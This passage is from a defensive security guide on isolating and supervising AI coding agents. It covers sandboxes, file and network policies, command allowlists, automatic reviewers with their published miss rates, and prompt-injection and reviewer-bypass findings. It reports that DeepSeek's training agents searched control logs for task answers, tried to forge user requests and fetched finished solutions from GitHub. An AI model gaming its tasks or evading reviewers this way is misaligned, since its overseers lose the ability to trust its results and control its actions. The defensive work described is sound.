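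The shared kernel is the weak point, even without an attacker. One of DeepSeek's agents ran an ordinary text search over every file it could see, including special files that expose information about the kernel. Reading one of them triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. In another case, an agent working on a security exercise crashed its own kernel by running attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target machine.

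DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so a crash or escape has another boundary to cross before it reaches the physical machine. A company could do the same by renting a virtual machine that runs only agents' containers. A container running directly on a developer's laptop offers less protection, but it still keeps a script away from files that nobody has shared with the container.

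### Containers with an intercepted kernel interface

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a program called the Sentry between a container and the host's kernel. The Sentry answers many system calls itself and never hands one from the container straight to the host. When it needs a file or the network, it makes its own request to the host's kernel. The kernel is still shared, but hostile code can reach less of it. NVIDIA prefers this to a plain container and considers it potentially weaker than a full virtual machine.

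Each interception takes about 800 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for an ordinary system call, according to a post about gVisor's use at Ant, a Chinese financial technology company (gVisor, 2021). How much this slows a program depends on how many system calls it makes. At Ant, 70% of applications slowed by less than 1%, and another 25% by less than 3%.

gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor does not slow pure calculation but can greatly slow programs that constantly exchange small messages or open many files. Most of the guide's tests use an old, slow mode, so current users should see better results. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on AI agents in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection and 20% to 40% slower sequential file reads. These delays matter little for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model, but they would affect a large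 software build more because it opens thousands of files.

gVisor is a reasonable choice when an agent reads text from strangers and the company already runs containers, especially where virtual machines are unavailable.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, run by software called a hypervisor. A microVM is a virtual machine reduced to the few parts that a short job needs. If the code inside crashes or takes over its kernel, it damages only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it would also have to compromise the hypervisor.

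A virtual machine still shares the host's hardware and any folder the user gives it access to. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, shares the current project folder because Claude Code users expect it. The agent can't touch the rest of the disk, but it can read, change or destroy anything in that folder.

Companies that run strangers' code often choose microVMs. Amazon uses its own, Firecracker, for its Lambda service, which runs customers' programs on request. Gemini also runs code in microVMs by default, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

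*A Fresh Look* gives some reason to doubt that a virtual machine is always safer. It measured how much of the host kernel's code ran under each method, and found containers close to the best. Kata Containers, which wraps each container in a small virtual machine, did no better than an ordinary container. But the amount of kernel code that runs is an indirect measure of danger. Code in a container can choose its own system calls to the host's kernel, whereas code in a virtual machine first has to break through another layer. DeepSeek's crashes show why that layer is useful. The study is also five years old, and all these systems have changed since.

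### What the methods cost in practice

Published start-up times vary with which steps are counted. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that Firecracker takes about 12 milliseconds to start and another 125 to reach the first process inside it. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) reports 2.4 seconds for Firecracker, probably because the measurement includes more of the set-up. The paper also gives Docker's time as 0.57 seconds in this comparison but 0.38 in its summary. Moore and Zenla sell a competing product, but their figures are still useful for comparing methods.

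| Method | Shared with the host | Start-up time | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on a process | The kernel and every file the rules leave open | About 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) | An agent's mistakes and injected scripts on one developer's machine |
| Container | The kernel | 0.57 s (Moore and Zenla) | The same threats, when a team also needs a repeatable environment |
| gVisor | A smaller part of the kernel | 0.68 s (Moore and Zenla) | Code influenced by strangers, on machines that already run containers |
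| Kata Containers or Firecracker | The hardware and the hypervisor | 1.9 s or 2.4 s (Moore and Zenla) | Code that may attack the kernel, or several customers on one machine |

Suppose an agent runs 60 commands during a task. Starting a new Firecracker microVM for each would add 144 seconds at the slower figure of 2.4 seconds per start. Starting a Docker container for each would add 34 seconds, and process restrictions would add about a third of a second in total. A single microVM for the whole task would add only 2.4 seconds, while 60 model replies at 2 to 10 seconds each would take two to ten minutes. Start-up time is therefore a poor reason to avoid microVMs, as long as the agent doesn't start a new one for every command.

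Loading software can take longer than isolating it. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that creating a gVisor sandbox took about 0.3 seconds, while loading a common data-analysis package from disk took 1 to 7 seconds, depending on the package and whether someone had prepared it in advance. When the machine first had to download an environment containing three such packages, the whole process took 17.4 seconds. Restoring a saved copy of a sandbox with the package already loaded took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. A team with a slow sandbox should look at package loading before weakening the isolation.

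MicroVMs can also cost more. Firecracker needs processor features that many rented cloud machines don't offer, because those are already virtual machines, so using it can mean renting a whole physical server. Moore and Zenla put Amazon's price for one at more than $4 an hour, against less than one cent for its smallest virtual machine.

### Which files the code can read and write

A strong boundary does little good if its settings allow everything, and file access is the natural first thing to restrict. The code needs to read its project, the programming language's files and any installed packages. It rarely needs the rest of the developer's home folder, which holds keys, browser data and other projects. NVIDIA suggests that if the sandbox needs outside files to reproduce the developer's environment, it should read them during start-up and then lose access.

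Blocking access to folders outside the project doesn't protect secrets inside it. Many projects keep passwords in a settings file next to the code. The developer should move the passwords out of the project before starting the agent, or keep that file out of the folder that code in the sandbox can read.

NVIDIA treats limits on writing as mandatory and limits on reading as strongly recommended. A file that the code leaves behind can do harm after the sandbox has closed, because some files run automatically. If a script adds commands to the shell's start-up file, for example, they run outside the sandbox, with all of the developer's access, whenever the developer opens a terminal window. A script could also change another tool's settings so that the tool sends its data to a different address. The sandbox should refuse all writes outside the project and a temporary folder.

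Some files inside the project also need protection. Check Point's work on Claude Code showed that a project's settings can make the harness run commands by itself. NVIDIA recommends that an agent never be able to change its own settings, even with the user's approval, and that the user edit them by hand. The same goes for files that hold the agent's standing instructions, because a sentence added there can affect every later session.

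Sandlock can hold all of a script's file changes in a separate layer and let the harness keep or discard them when the script ends. Discarding them restores the files if the script deleted half the project, but it doesn't undo a message the script has already sent.

### Which addresses the code can contact

An agent's script is safest with no network access, and many scripts don't need any. If a script does need the network, the sandbox should allow only a short list of addresses for the task. NVIDIA recommends that a user's approval of any other address apply only once, so that an attacker can't exploit a reasonable exception later. It also recommends a company-wide list of forbidden addresses that no user can override.

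Domain name lookups need separate attention because they can carry data out, as in the ping attack on Claude Code. NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to designated servers. This helps only if those servers refuse names that the task doesn't need, because an ordinary lookup server forwards unfamiliar names to whoever controls the domain.

Sandlock looks up each permitted domain name once, before the script starts, and keeps that address for the rest of the run, so an attacker can't redirect the name to a different machine later. But a developer can't permit a whole family of names with one entry, and the script will lose access to any site that changes its address during a long run.

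Limiting a script by address is still coarse, because many services and customers can share one address, and a script that may contact a site can normally use all of it. Sandlock can also permit only certain requests, such as reading one page but not posting to it. To do this for encrypted traffic, it has to install its own certificate in the sandbox so that it can decrypt the requests. Without the certificate, it can check only the destination of encrypted traffic.

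### What to wipe between runs

A sandbox that stays in use collects old credentials, downloaded packages, customer data and scripts from earlier tasks. NVIDIA recommends creating a new sandbox for each task or replacing the sandbox on a fixed schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine. With weekly replacement, an attacker could find up to a week's material, so this suits one person's work on one project better than an agent that reads bug reports from strangers.

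Wiping everything means users have to set up their tools, logins and everything else again. In Prasakis's survey, 8 of the 33 current and former sandbox users complained about this. SideKernel therefore has a command that saves installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, but it would also save any malicious package.

A better compromise is to keep a base that the agent can't change and discard what each run adds to it. Sivaraman and colleagues do this by giving every sandbox the same read-only files and a temporary layer for its own changes. Data left over from building the base can still end up in it. DeepSeek lets agents build environments for other agents, so it uses separate accounts for building and running, and removes leftover data before it saves an environment. Otherwise, the answers to a test could end up in the sandbox where an agent takes it.

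### A policy for the refund example

The refund agent has to install a package, run its script and tests, and open a pull request. Each step needs different access, so the company should give each its own rules.

| | Installing the package | Running the script and tests | Opening the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can read | The project's list of packages | The project and the installed packages | The changed project files |
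| Can write | The package folder | The project, except settings and instruction files, and a temporary folder | Nothing |
| Can contact | The company's package server | The test database | The code-hosting site, through the credential proxy |
| Can look up | That server's name | That database's name | That site's name |
| Credential | None | Read-only access to the refunds table | None inside; the proxy adds it |
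| Kept afterwards | The package folder | The changed project files | The pull request |

Installing a package often runs code that the package's author wrote. That code needs the network, so the sandbox should contain nothing worth stealing while that code runs. Once the package is installed, the tests can use it without connecting to the package server. Wang and Zheng give this as an example of a limit that one fixed set of rules can't express. Sandlock lets the harness detect when the tests start and then cut off the network. The harness shouldn't rely on a program's name to recognise hostile code, because an attacker can rename the program.

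Using two sandboxes is simpler. The harness installs the packages in one, copies out the package folder, and gives it to the test sandbox as read-only. Because the installation sandbox gets only the list of packages, it can't send out customer rows that an earlier script saved in the project. DeepSeek's system also changes network rules between stages of a task, and it can allow one package source while blocking another.

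The agent may find out while working that it needs another package. Sivaraman and colleagues examined 6,833 recorded agent sessions and found that 30.8% loaded new packages after their first step. The policy therefore has to let the agent return to the installation stage, where a fresh sandbox gets the package under the same rules. Otherwise, the developer will probably open the network for the whole session.

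A package server that the company runs itself also helps. It can offer only packages the company has accepted, and information hidden in a request stays inside the company, provided the server doesn't forward unknown requests to a public site.

The table omits the public issue because the harness can fetch it and add it to the prompt, so the generated code has no reason to contact the issue page. Most ordinary tools should work under these rules, since Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node and common build and test programs unmodified in Sandlock. The main adjustment was to give each tool access to its temporary folder.

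### Keeping the harness apart from the code

The harness needs its own secrets, including the API key for the model. When a developer puts the harness and the generated code in the same sandbox, the sandbox protects the rest of the laptop, but the code can still read whatever the harness can. It might take the API key from the harness's settings or use a connection the harness has left open.

Ubl and Arora compare the possible arrangements, from least to most secure. Their employer, Vercel, sells both the separate sandboxes they recommend and the service on which Vercel suggests running the harness.

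| Arrangement | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and code run together, with no sandbox | Nothing | Secrets, files and every reachable service |
| The same, with a credential proxy | Secrets the proxy holds, which the code can't copy | Files, and use of the secrets through the proxy |
| Harness and code share one sandbox | The rest of the machine | The harness's secrets, or their use through a proxy |
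| Harness and code run in separate sandboxes | The harness's secrets and the rest of the machine | Any credential the code itself needs |
| Separate sandboxes, with a credential proxy | All of these, with no credential for the code to copy | Use of the proxy while the code runs |

The argument for running the harness outside the sandbox doesn't depend on which vendor makes it. The model requests each command through the harness, so the harness can send the command to a different machine without changes to the model. Separation also lets a company remove the model provider's address from the list of addresses the sandbox can reach. That address has to stay open when the harness runs in the same sandbox as the code. SideKernel, for example, can cut off a sandbox's network but leaves Anthropic's address available so that Claude Code can keep working.

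DeepSeek's experience gives some independent support. Its sandboxes can reach the trusted computers that run its training only through one controlled entrance. But some of DeepSeek's own control software runs inside the sandboxes, and its agents searched that software's log files for the answers to their tasks and tried to forge requests from the user. Nobody had told them to do this, but they were in training, where correct answers earned a reward. DeepSeek then had to add rules protecting those files and connections. Code may end up using anything the harness leaves within its reach.

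Running two environments takes more work than running one, and on a laptop the second may need a virtual machine. Developers who can't do that yet can still get much of the benefit from a shared sandbox with a credential proxy outside it, which is how SideKernel works. Starting another machine is easy in a company's cloud systems, so there is little reason to use a single environment there.

### What a sandbox leaves open

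Even in a perfect sandbox, code can misuse the destinations it is permitted to reach. DeepSeek's agents were allowed to use package-download services, and they used them to fetch code from GitHub, a code-hosting site, where they looked for finished solutions to their tasks. The pull request in the refund example is also a permitted route that code could misuse.

Google likewise says that a microVM protects the computer, but the Gemini agent inside still reads emails and web pages that may contain hidden instructions, and it could leak data by opening a link that an attacker has written. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that limit which links Gemini can open. A company can similarly limit where its agent can send data, but it can't block a destination that the task needs. This is another reason to fill the test database with invented records.

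The other gap is that files leave the sandbox when the work is done, and software outside may trust them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026), written for the company Pillar Security, reports that agents in four widely used coding tools could escape their sandboxes, usually by writing a file that trusted software outside later acted on.

A stronger virtual machine wouldn't fix this by itself, because the developer still wants to copy the files out. Treating everything that comes out as untrusted helps. The harness can refuse to copy out settings files and programs, and the developer can open the project in a sandboxed editor. The build system that tests the pull request needs limits too, since it will run the agent's code on a machine that may hold the company's credentials.

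## Deciding which commands run without asking a person

With a sandbox, fewer commands need permission, because a script that can only reach the project's files and a test database can do little harm. But some commands need access outside the sandbox. In the refund example, the agent has to open a pull request, and it may ask to install a new package or read the live database. Something has to decide whether to allow each request.

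Fixed rules can decide whether a command runs by comparing it with a list. An automatic reviewer, usually a second model, can judge the command against what the user asked for. A person can also read the command and approve or reject it. Most products combine these methods. Claude Code, for example, applies its fixed rules first, then sends many of the remaining commands to a model or to the user, depending on the mode.

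### Forbidden commands and allowed commands

A denylist names commands that may never run, and an allowlist names commands that may run without asking a person. They differ mainly in what happens to a command that nobody thought of, which runs if there is only a denylist but waits for approval if there is an allowlist.

Claude Code supports both allow and deny rules, plus ask rules for commands that always prompt the user. According to Anthropic, the harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. A team that denies every command for a cloud service therefore can't make an exception for one harmless command. The harness enforces these rules, so an injected instruction can't bypass them by persuading the model.

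Denylists usually have large gaps. In *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), Chen and Lin examined 1,709 denylists that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them failed to block everything they were meant to block, and completing a list would take an average of 217 more commands. The test covered only file operations, so it doesn't measure how well the lists control network commands.

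Thakker told Help Net Security that a short denylist is a reasonable start, but that he would use an allowlist for any agent with a terminal. With an allowlist, the agent stops more often at first, until the team has listed the commands its work needs.

### Why matching the text is weak

Both kinds of list usually match the text of a command, and the same command can be written in many ways. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads changes to a repository. The rule doesn't match if the agent puts an option before "push". Anthropic says such a rule covers the form Claude usually writes and is not a security boundary. It recommends sandboxing for limits that shouldn't depend on how a command is written.

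Scripts make the problem worse. When an agent saves a script to a file and runs it, the harness checks only the command that starts the script against its rules. Allowing that command permits everything the script can do, but forbidding it stops most of the agent's useful work.

The same command can also have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program. The standard clean-up command deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, because each project defines what that command does.

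An allowlist has a similar weakness if it lets the agent both edit and run the project's tests, because the agent could put any code in a test and then run it with an approved command. A coding agent needs both permissions, so even a careful allowlist depends on the sandbox.

### A ten-line policy for the refund example

Thakker drafted ten lines for a coding agent's command policy and said that the harness should enforce them. The table below adapts them to the refund example, and its last column lists controls that would still apply if the harness made a mistake.

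| | Rule | What still applies if the harness fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent works in a fresh copy of the billing repository and can't use files elsewhere, apart from a temporary folder | The sandbox |
| 2 | It may edit the code and run the project's build, test and formatting commands without asking | The sandbox |
| 3 | It may run scripts it writes, with read-only access to the refunds table in the test database | The sandbox and the database account |
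| 4 | Any other command needs a person's approval | The sandbox |
| 5 | It holds no passwords or keys and can't open files that contain them | The credential proxy and the sandbox |
| 6 | Packages come only from the company's package server, and a package new to the project needs a person's approval | The network rules and the package server |
| 7 | It may save work to its own branch, a separate line of changes in the repository, and open a pull request, but it can't merge the change | The code-hosting site's rules |
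| 8 | It can't contact the live database or post on the public issue | The network rules and the proxy's list of permitted actions |
| 9 | It can't change this policy, its settings or its instruction files | The sandbox's limits on writing |
| 10 | The harness logs every command with the agent's identity and task, and ends the session at a set time or cost | The logs and limits of the database and the cloud account |

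Line 3 departs from Thakker's draft, which would have the agent ask before running anything except approved tools. The refund agent needs to write its own scripts to investigate the fault, so the policy permits them and relies on the sandbox and the database account. Line 8 is stricter than the draft, which would have the agent stop and ask before changing shared data. This task never requires the live database, so the agent has no need to ask.

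### How automatic reviewers work

Automatic reviewers are now common. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't turn off all the checks, so a hostile project can't disable them all that way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which the agent can read files and edit the project without review, since developers can inspect and reverse edits. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a model called the classifier, unless a narrow rule already allows them. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let any script run. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about any command it flagged. When the classifier blocks an action,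 the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad command, and removes the output because it may contain text written by an attacker. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

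Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs by default without network access, in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that a second agent reviews only requests that would otherwise pause for a person, such as a command that has to leave the sandbox. This reviewer does receive tool output and can make its own read-only checks, so it could find out where the job number came from. However, tool output can also expose it to an attacker's text.

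Google's Policy Guardian inspects commands, file edits and any scripts a command refers to before they run. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations, and a model checks ambiguous or riskier ones against the user's request and the session history. According to Google, it can block a command, ask the user or send the agent feedback so that it tries a safer approach. A separate Action Safety Agent checks actions on websites and connected tools, and asks for confirmation before those with a serious effect, even if the user has chosen "Always allow".

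### Published error rates

A reviewer can err by letting a harmful command through or by stopping a harmless one. The makers measured these errors in different ways, so readers can't use the figures below to rank the products.

| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 17% of 52 real cases; 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff |
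| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% of invented cases in which the agent overreached; 0.7% of invented prompt injections | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Google Policy Guardian | None given | None given |

The 17% figure comes from real work but rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history.

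The figures for Codex come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The 0.9% may overstate the false alarms, because some of the refusals may have been correct. In the paper's example of how the sandbox reduces the reviewer's work, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

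Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against a GPT model with Codex's reviewer. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the test is stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. OpenAI had also released a new version of Codex's reviewer by the time the results appeared.

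Wu and colleagues tested a harder problem, in which the harmful action is inside a program that the user asks the agent to run. They built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. The agent caused harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no reviewer and in 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode.

Caper runs the command before judging it. It saves a copy of the environment, runs the command with the network off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to make. A model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. The rate of harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless counterparts. When the same model had to predict the effects instead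 of observing them, the rate of harm fell further, to 3.9%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts.

This is good evidence for judging a command by its effects, with some reservations. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the 102 tasks. They ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so the 62.7% doesn't describe the product as Anthropic ships it. None of the tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper, and a hostile program might do nothing harmful when it detects a trial run. A trial run also can't show the full result of a command that has to contact an outside system. Approval typically took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report of effects.

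### Consent fatigue

People who face many approval prompts get used to clicking yes, so the prompts stop working as a check. This is called consent fatigue. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic warns of this risk when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts and later reported 97%.

If almost every command is harmless, a careful person will approve almost every command, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Codex's reviewer, for example, approves about 99% of the requests it gets. Anthropic ran a more informative test. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode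 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so developers on real projects may do better. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. But the test environment alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, and the decline fits how users handle permission checks. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

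Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### What the error rates mean over a day

Suppose a company has 50 developers whose agents each run 200 commands a day, and that 1 command in 1,000 would do harm. Both figures are assumptions. They give 10,000 commands a day, of which 10 are harmful. Let *N* be the number of commands, *h* the harmful share, *d* the share of harmful commands that the reviewer detects and *f* the share of harmless commands that it stops. Then:

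missed harms = *N* × *h* × (1 − *d*)

needless stops = *N* × (1 − *h*) × *f*

Anthropic's published rates for auto mode are *d* = 83% and *f* = 0.4%. At these rates, the reviewer misses 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 1.7 harmful commands a day and stops 10,000 × 0.999 × 0.004 = 40 harmless ones. The table adds Anthropic's figures for the quick first check alone and for a person who has to approve every command.

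| Who decides | Detection rate | Missed harms a day | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's first check alone | 93.4% | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode's full review | 83% | 1.7 | 40 |
| A person, asked every time | 13.6% | 8.6 | 9,990 |

The person's detection rate comes from the planted commands, which were probably easier to recognise, since auto mode caught 89% of them. A needless stop is also less disruptive when a model makes the decision, because the agent often finds another way. If 3 in 7 stops reached a person, as in OpenAI's illustration, the 40 stops would interrupt people about 17 times across the company. Asking every time would mean 200 questions a day for each developer, which would take more than half an hour at an assumed ten seconds each.

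Even with a good reviewer, most stops are false alarms. Here the reviewer is right in about 8 of 48 stops. If only 1 command in 10,000 were harmful, it would be right in about 1 stop in 50. Developers who find that most stops are false alarms may start overriding the reviewer without reading its reasons.

A sandbox reduces false alarms because fewer commands need review. If only 720 of the 10,000 commands needed it, as in OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer would stop about 3 harmless commands a day. But if all 10 harmful commands were among the 720, the reviewer would still miss 1.7 of them a day, or more than 400 in a working year, so other controls have to limit what a missed command can do.

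### Approving plans and irreversible actions

One way to ask people fewer and better questions is to have the agent present a plan before it changes anything, as Claude Code's Plan Mode does. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans were surely rejected for their approach rather than their safety, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans.

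In the refund example, the plan might be to reproduce the fault in the test database, correct the calculation, run the tests and open a pull request. The developer can judge this plan in a few seconds, and would then notice if the agent asked to use the live database. Anthropic cautions that plans help only if they are short enough to read. The harness or the sandbox must also enforce the plan's limits, because the agent may read hostile text after the developer approves the plan, and that text could lead it to do something else.

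Another way is to ask a person only about actions that are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether someone can reverse them and by how much damage a mistake would cause. If the categories are too broad, the system blocks safe actions, and if they are too fine, they become a burden to maintain. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that uses a simple version of this approach. Agents can read files and edit the user's project without asking, but they must always ask before submitting a workflow (a large set of linked computing jobs), even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

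The harness can't always determine whether an action is irreversible. Deleting a table is harmless in a test database that a script rebuilds every night but disastrous in the live one. Anthropic similarly told NIST that a model can't always determine from inside a session how much an action matters. The company using the agent therefore has to specify which systems are live. Thakker suggests a further rule that doesn't require judging each action: once an agent has read text from outsiders, it needs a person's approval to send data out or do anything with serious consequences. The refund agent reads a public issue at the start, so under this rule a person would have to approve its pull request before the agent opens it.

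### Limits outside the reviewer

In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute got harmful commands past the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI told the magazine that the fault lies in giving one process untrusted text, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection.

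OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim that their reviewers are enough. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends isolated environments. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, under a network policy that permits expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

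The most important limits should therefore be in systems that the reviewer can't overrule. Thakker would have the code-hosting site protect the main branch, the firewall enforce network rules and the identity system control access to credentials. Administrators also have to check who can loosen these limits. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code says that users can let sandboxed commands read more, but can't override an administrator's deny rule.

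If the reviewer handles many routine requests, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox instead of training the reviewer to approve them. For example, a team might add one scratch folder to the sandbox or permit one exact test command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had permitted every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything without review.

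### Showing what will happen

The security company Wiz reports in *GhostApproval* that approval windows in several coding assistants did not show the real effect of the action users were approving. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Anthropic at first replied that the case fell outside its threat model because the user had trusted the project folder and approved the prompt. It later told Wiz that it had added a warning before receiving the report.

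Wiz argues that a user's consent means little if the prompt gave them wrong information. This is the stronger position, because the harness can find out what a command will affect, while the user sees only the prompt. Wiz recommends that the harness work out the real target before showing the prompt, warn the user if that target is outside the project, and change nothing until the user answers.

The same applies to the size of an action. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user might mean that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes everything from last month and everything that person ever sent. The prompt "Delete 4,212 emails, including 3,950 from other people" would probably reveal the misunderstanding, while "Run the delete script?" would not. A trial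 run like Caper's could supply such a count.

### Proposing and applying a change

When a live system needs to be changed, a company can let the agent propose the change but not apply it. Suppose the faulty calculation has already underpaid 36 customers. The agent could prepare a correction that lists each customer with the old and new refund amounts. Someone in the finance department would check the list, and a separate program with its own credential would then make the changes.

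The main reason to separate the permissions is that a reviewer's mistake then can't give the agent the power to make the change. Because the agent's credential can't alter the live table, neither a hostile issue nor a careless click in the developer's session can make the agent alter it. If one credential allowed both steps, the separation would depend on the agent following instructions.

The person also judges one finished change instead of the dozens of commands that lead up to it, and they can take their time because the agent isn't waiting in the middle of a task. The approver can be someone who knows about refunds, rather than the developer who wants the job finished. Thakker would also split changes to a company's servers this way, and the agent can list what each change would alter.

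The separation works only if the program applies exactly what the person approved. If the agent can edit the list after the finance department has checked it, the program may apply changes that nobody approved. The system should store a fixed copy of the approved list and cancel the approval if anything changes. Similarly, when a user overrides Codex's reviewer, the approval covers one retry of that exact action and not similar actions later.

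Proposing a change still carries the risks of a pull request, such as leaking private data. Separation also adds delay, and the delay is hard to justify for edits to a working copy that the developer can discard. Separation is most useful for changes to live data, shared systems and the main branch, where a mistake reaches other people before anyone can undo it.

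## Checking code that will be kept, and the packages it brings in

Once the refund agent opens its pull request, its throwaway script is no longer needed, but the corrected calculation may stay in use for years. If the company accepts the change, the billing service will run that calculation for every customer, under an account that can alter live refunds. The agent's sandbox and narrow credentials don't apply there, so customers depend on the checks the change passes before the company merges it. How thorough those checks need to be depends partly on how often agents write insecure code.

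### How often agents write insecure code

DryRun Security (2026), a company that sells a code scanner, published a study in March in which three coding agents each built the same two applications, one pull request at a time. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes the setup. Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.2 and Google's agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One application tracked children's allergies and family contacts, and the other was a browser racing game with high scores and multiplayer mode. The instructions described realistic products and did not mention security. DryRun scanned every pull request, as well as all the code before the agents started and after they finished.

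The scanner reported 143 issues, and 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) contained at least one. Some of these issues are probably duplicates. DryRun ran 38 scans, which matches one for each pull request, one at the start for each application and one at the end for each of the six finished versions. A flaw that entered early and stayed would then count twice. The final scans are a better guide to what users would have received.

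| Issues found | Before the agents started | Claude Code | Google's agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

DryRun has a commercial interest in finding flaws, and another scanner might have reported more or fewer. No human team built the same applications, so the study can't show whether people would have done better. Each agent built each application only once, too few runs to support DryRun's headline that Claude left the most serious flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

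Academic tests avoid some of these problems by running the code and attacking it. In BaxBench, a test from 2025, a model writes the server side of a small application. Ordinary tests check whether the application works, and prepared attacks check whether someone could break into it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an October run with 28 applications. Without security guidance, a model wrote 26 that worked, and 17 of these withstood every attack. In another run, an agent given written security requirements produced 19 working applications, of which 16 withstood the attacks. The two runs used different software frameworks, and only one used an agent, so the difference can't be credited to the requirements alone. In the agent's run, some attacks on 10 of the 28 applications failed to finish, which may make its result look better than it was.

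*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a harder test built from 186 features in open-source projects. A person had written each feature with a security flaw that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and had an agent rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. They then ran separate tests for whether the feature worked and whether the flaw had returned. The best agent produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%.

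One task involved the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could time the replies to learn which usernames exist, and an ordinary test that checks only the function's result would not detect the flaw. The secure version performs a dummy check so that every reply takes about the same time.

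SusVibes overstates how often everyday code is insecure, because Zhao and colleagues chose features whose first versions had security flaws. The original programmers would all have scored zero on security, so the test can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. Each task checks only for known flaws, though, so code that passes may have others.

### Whether security is catching up with correctness

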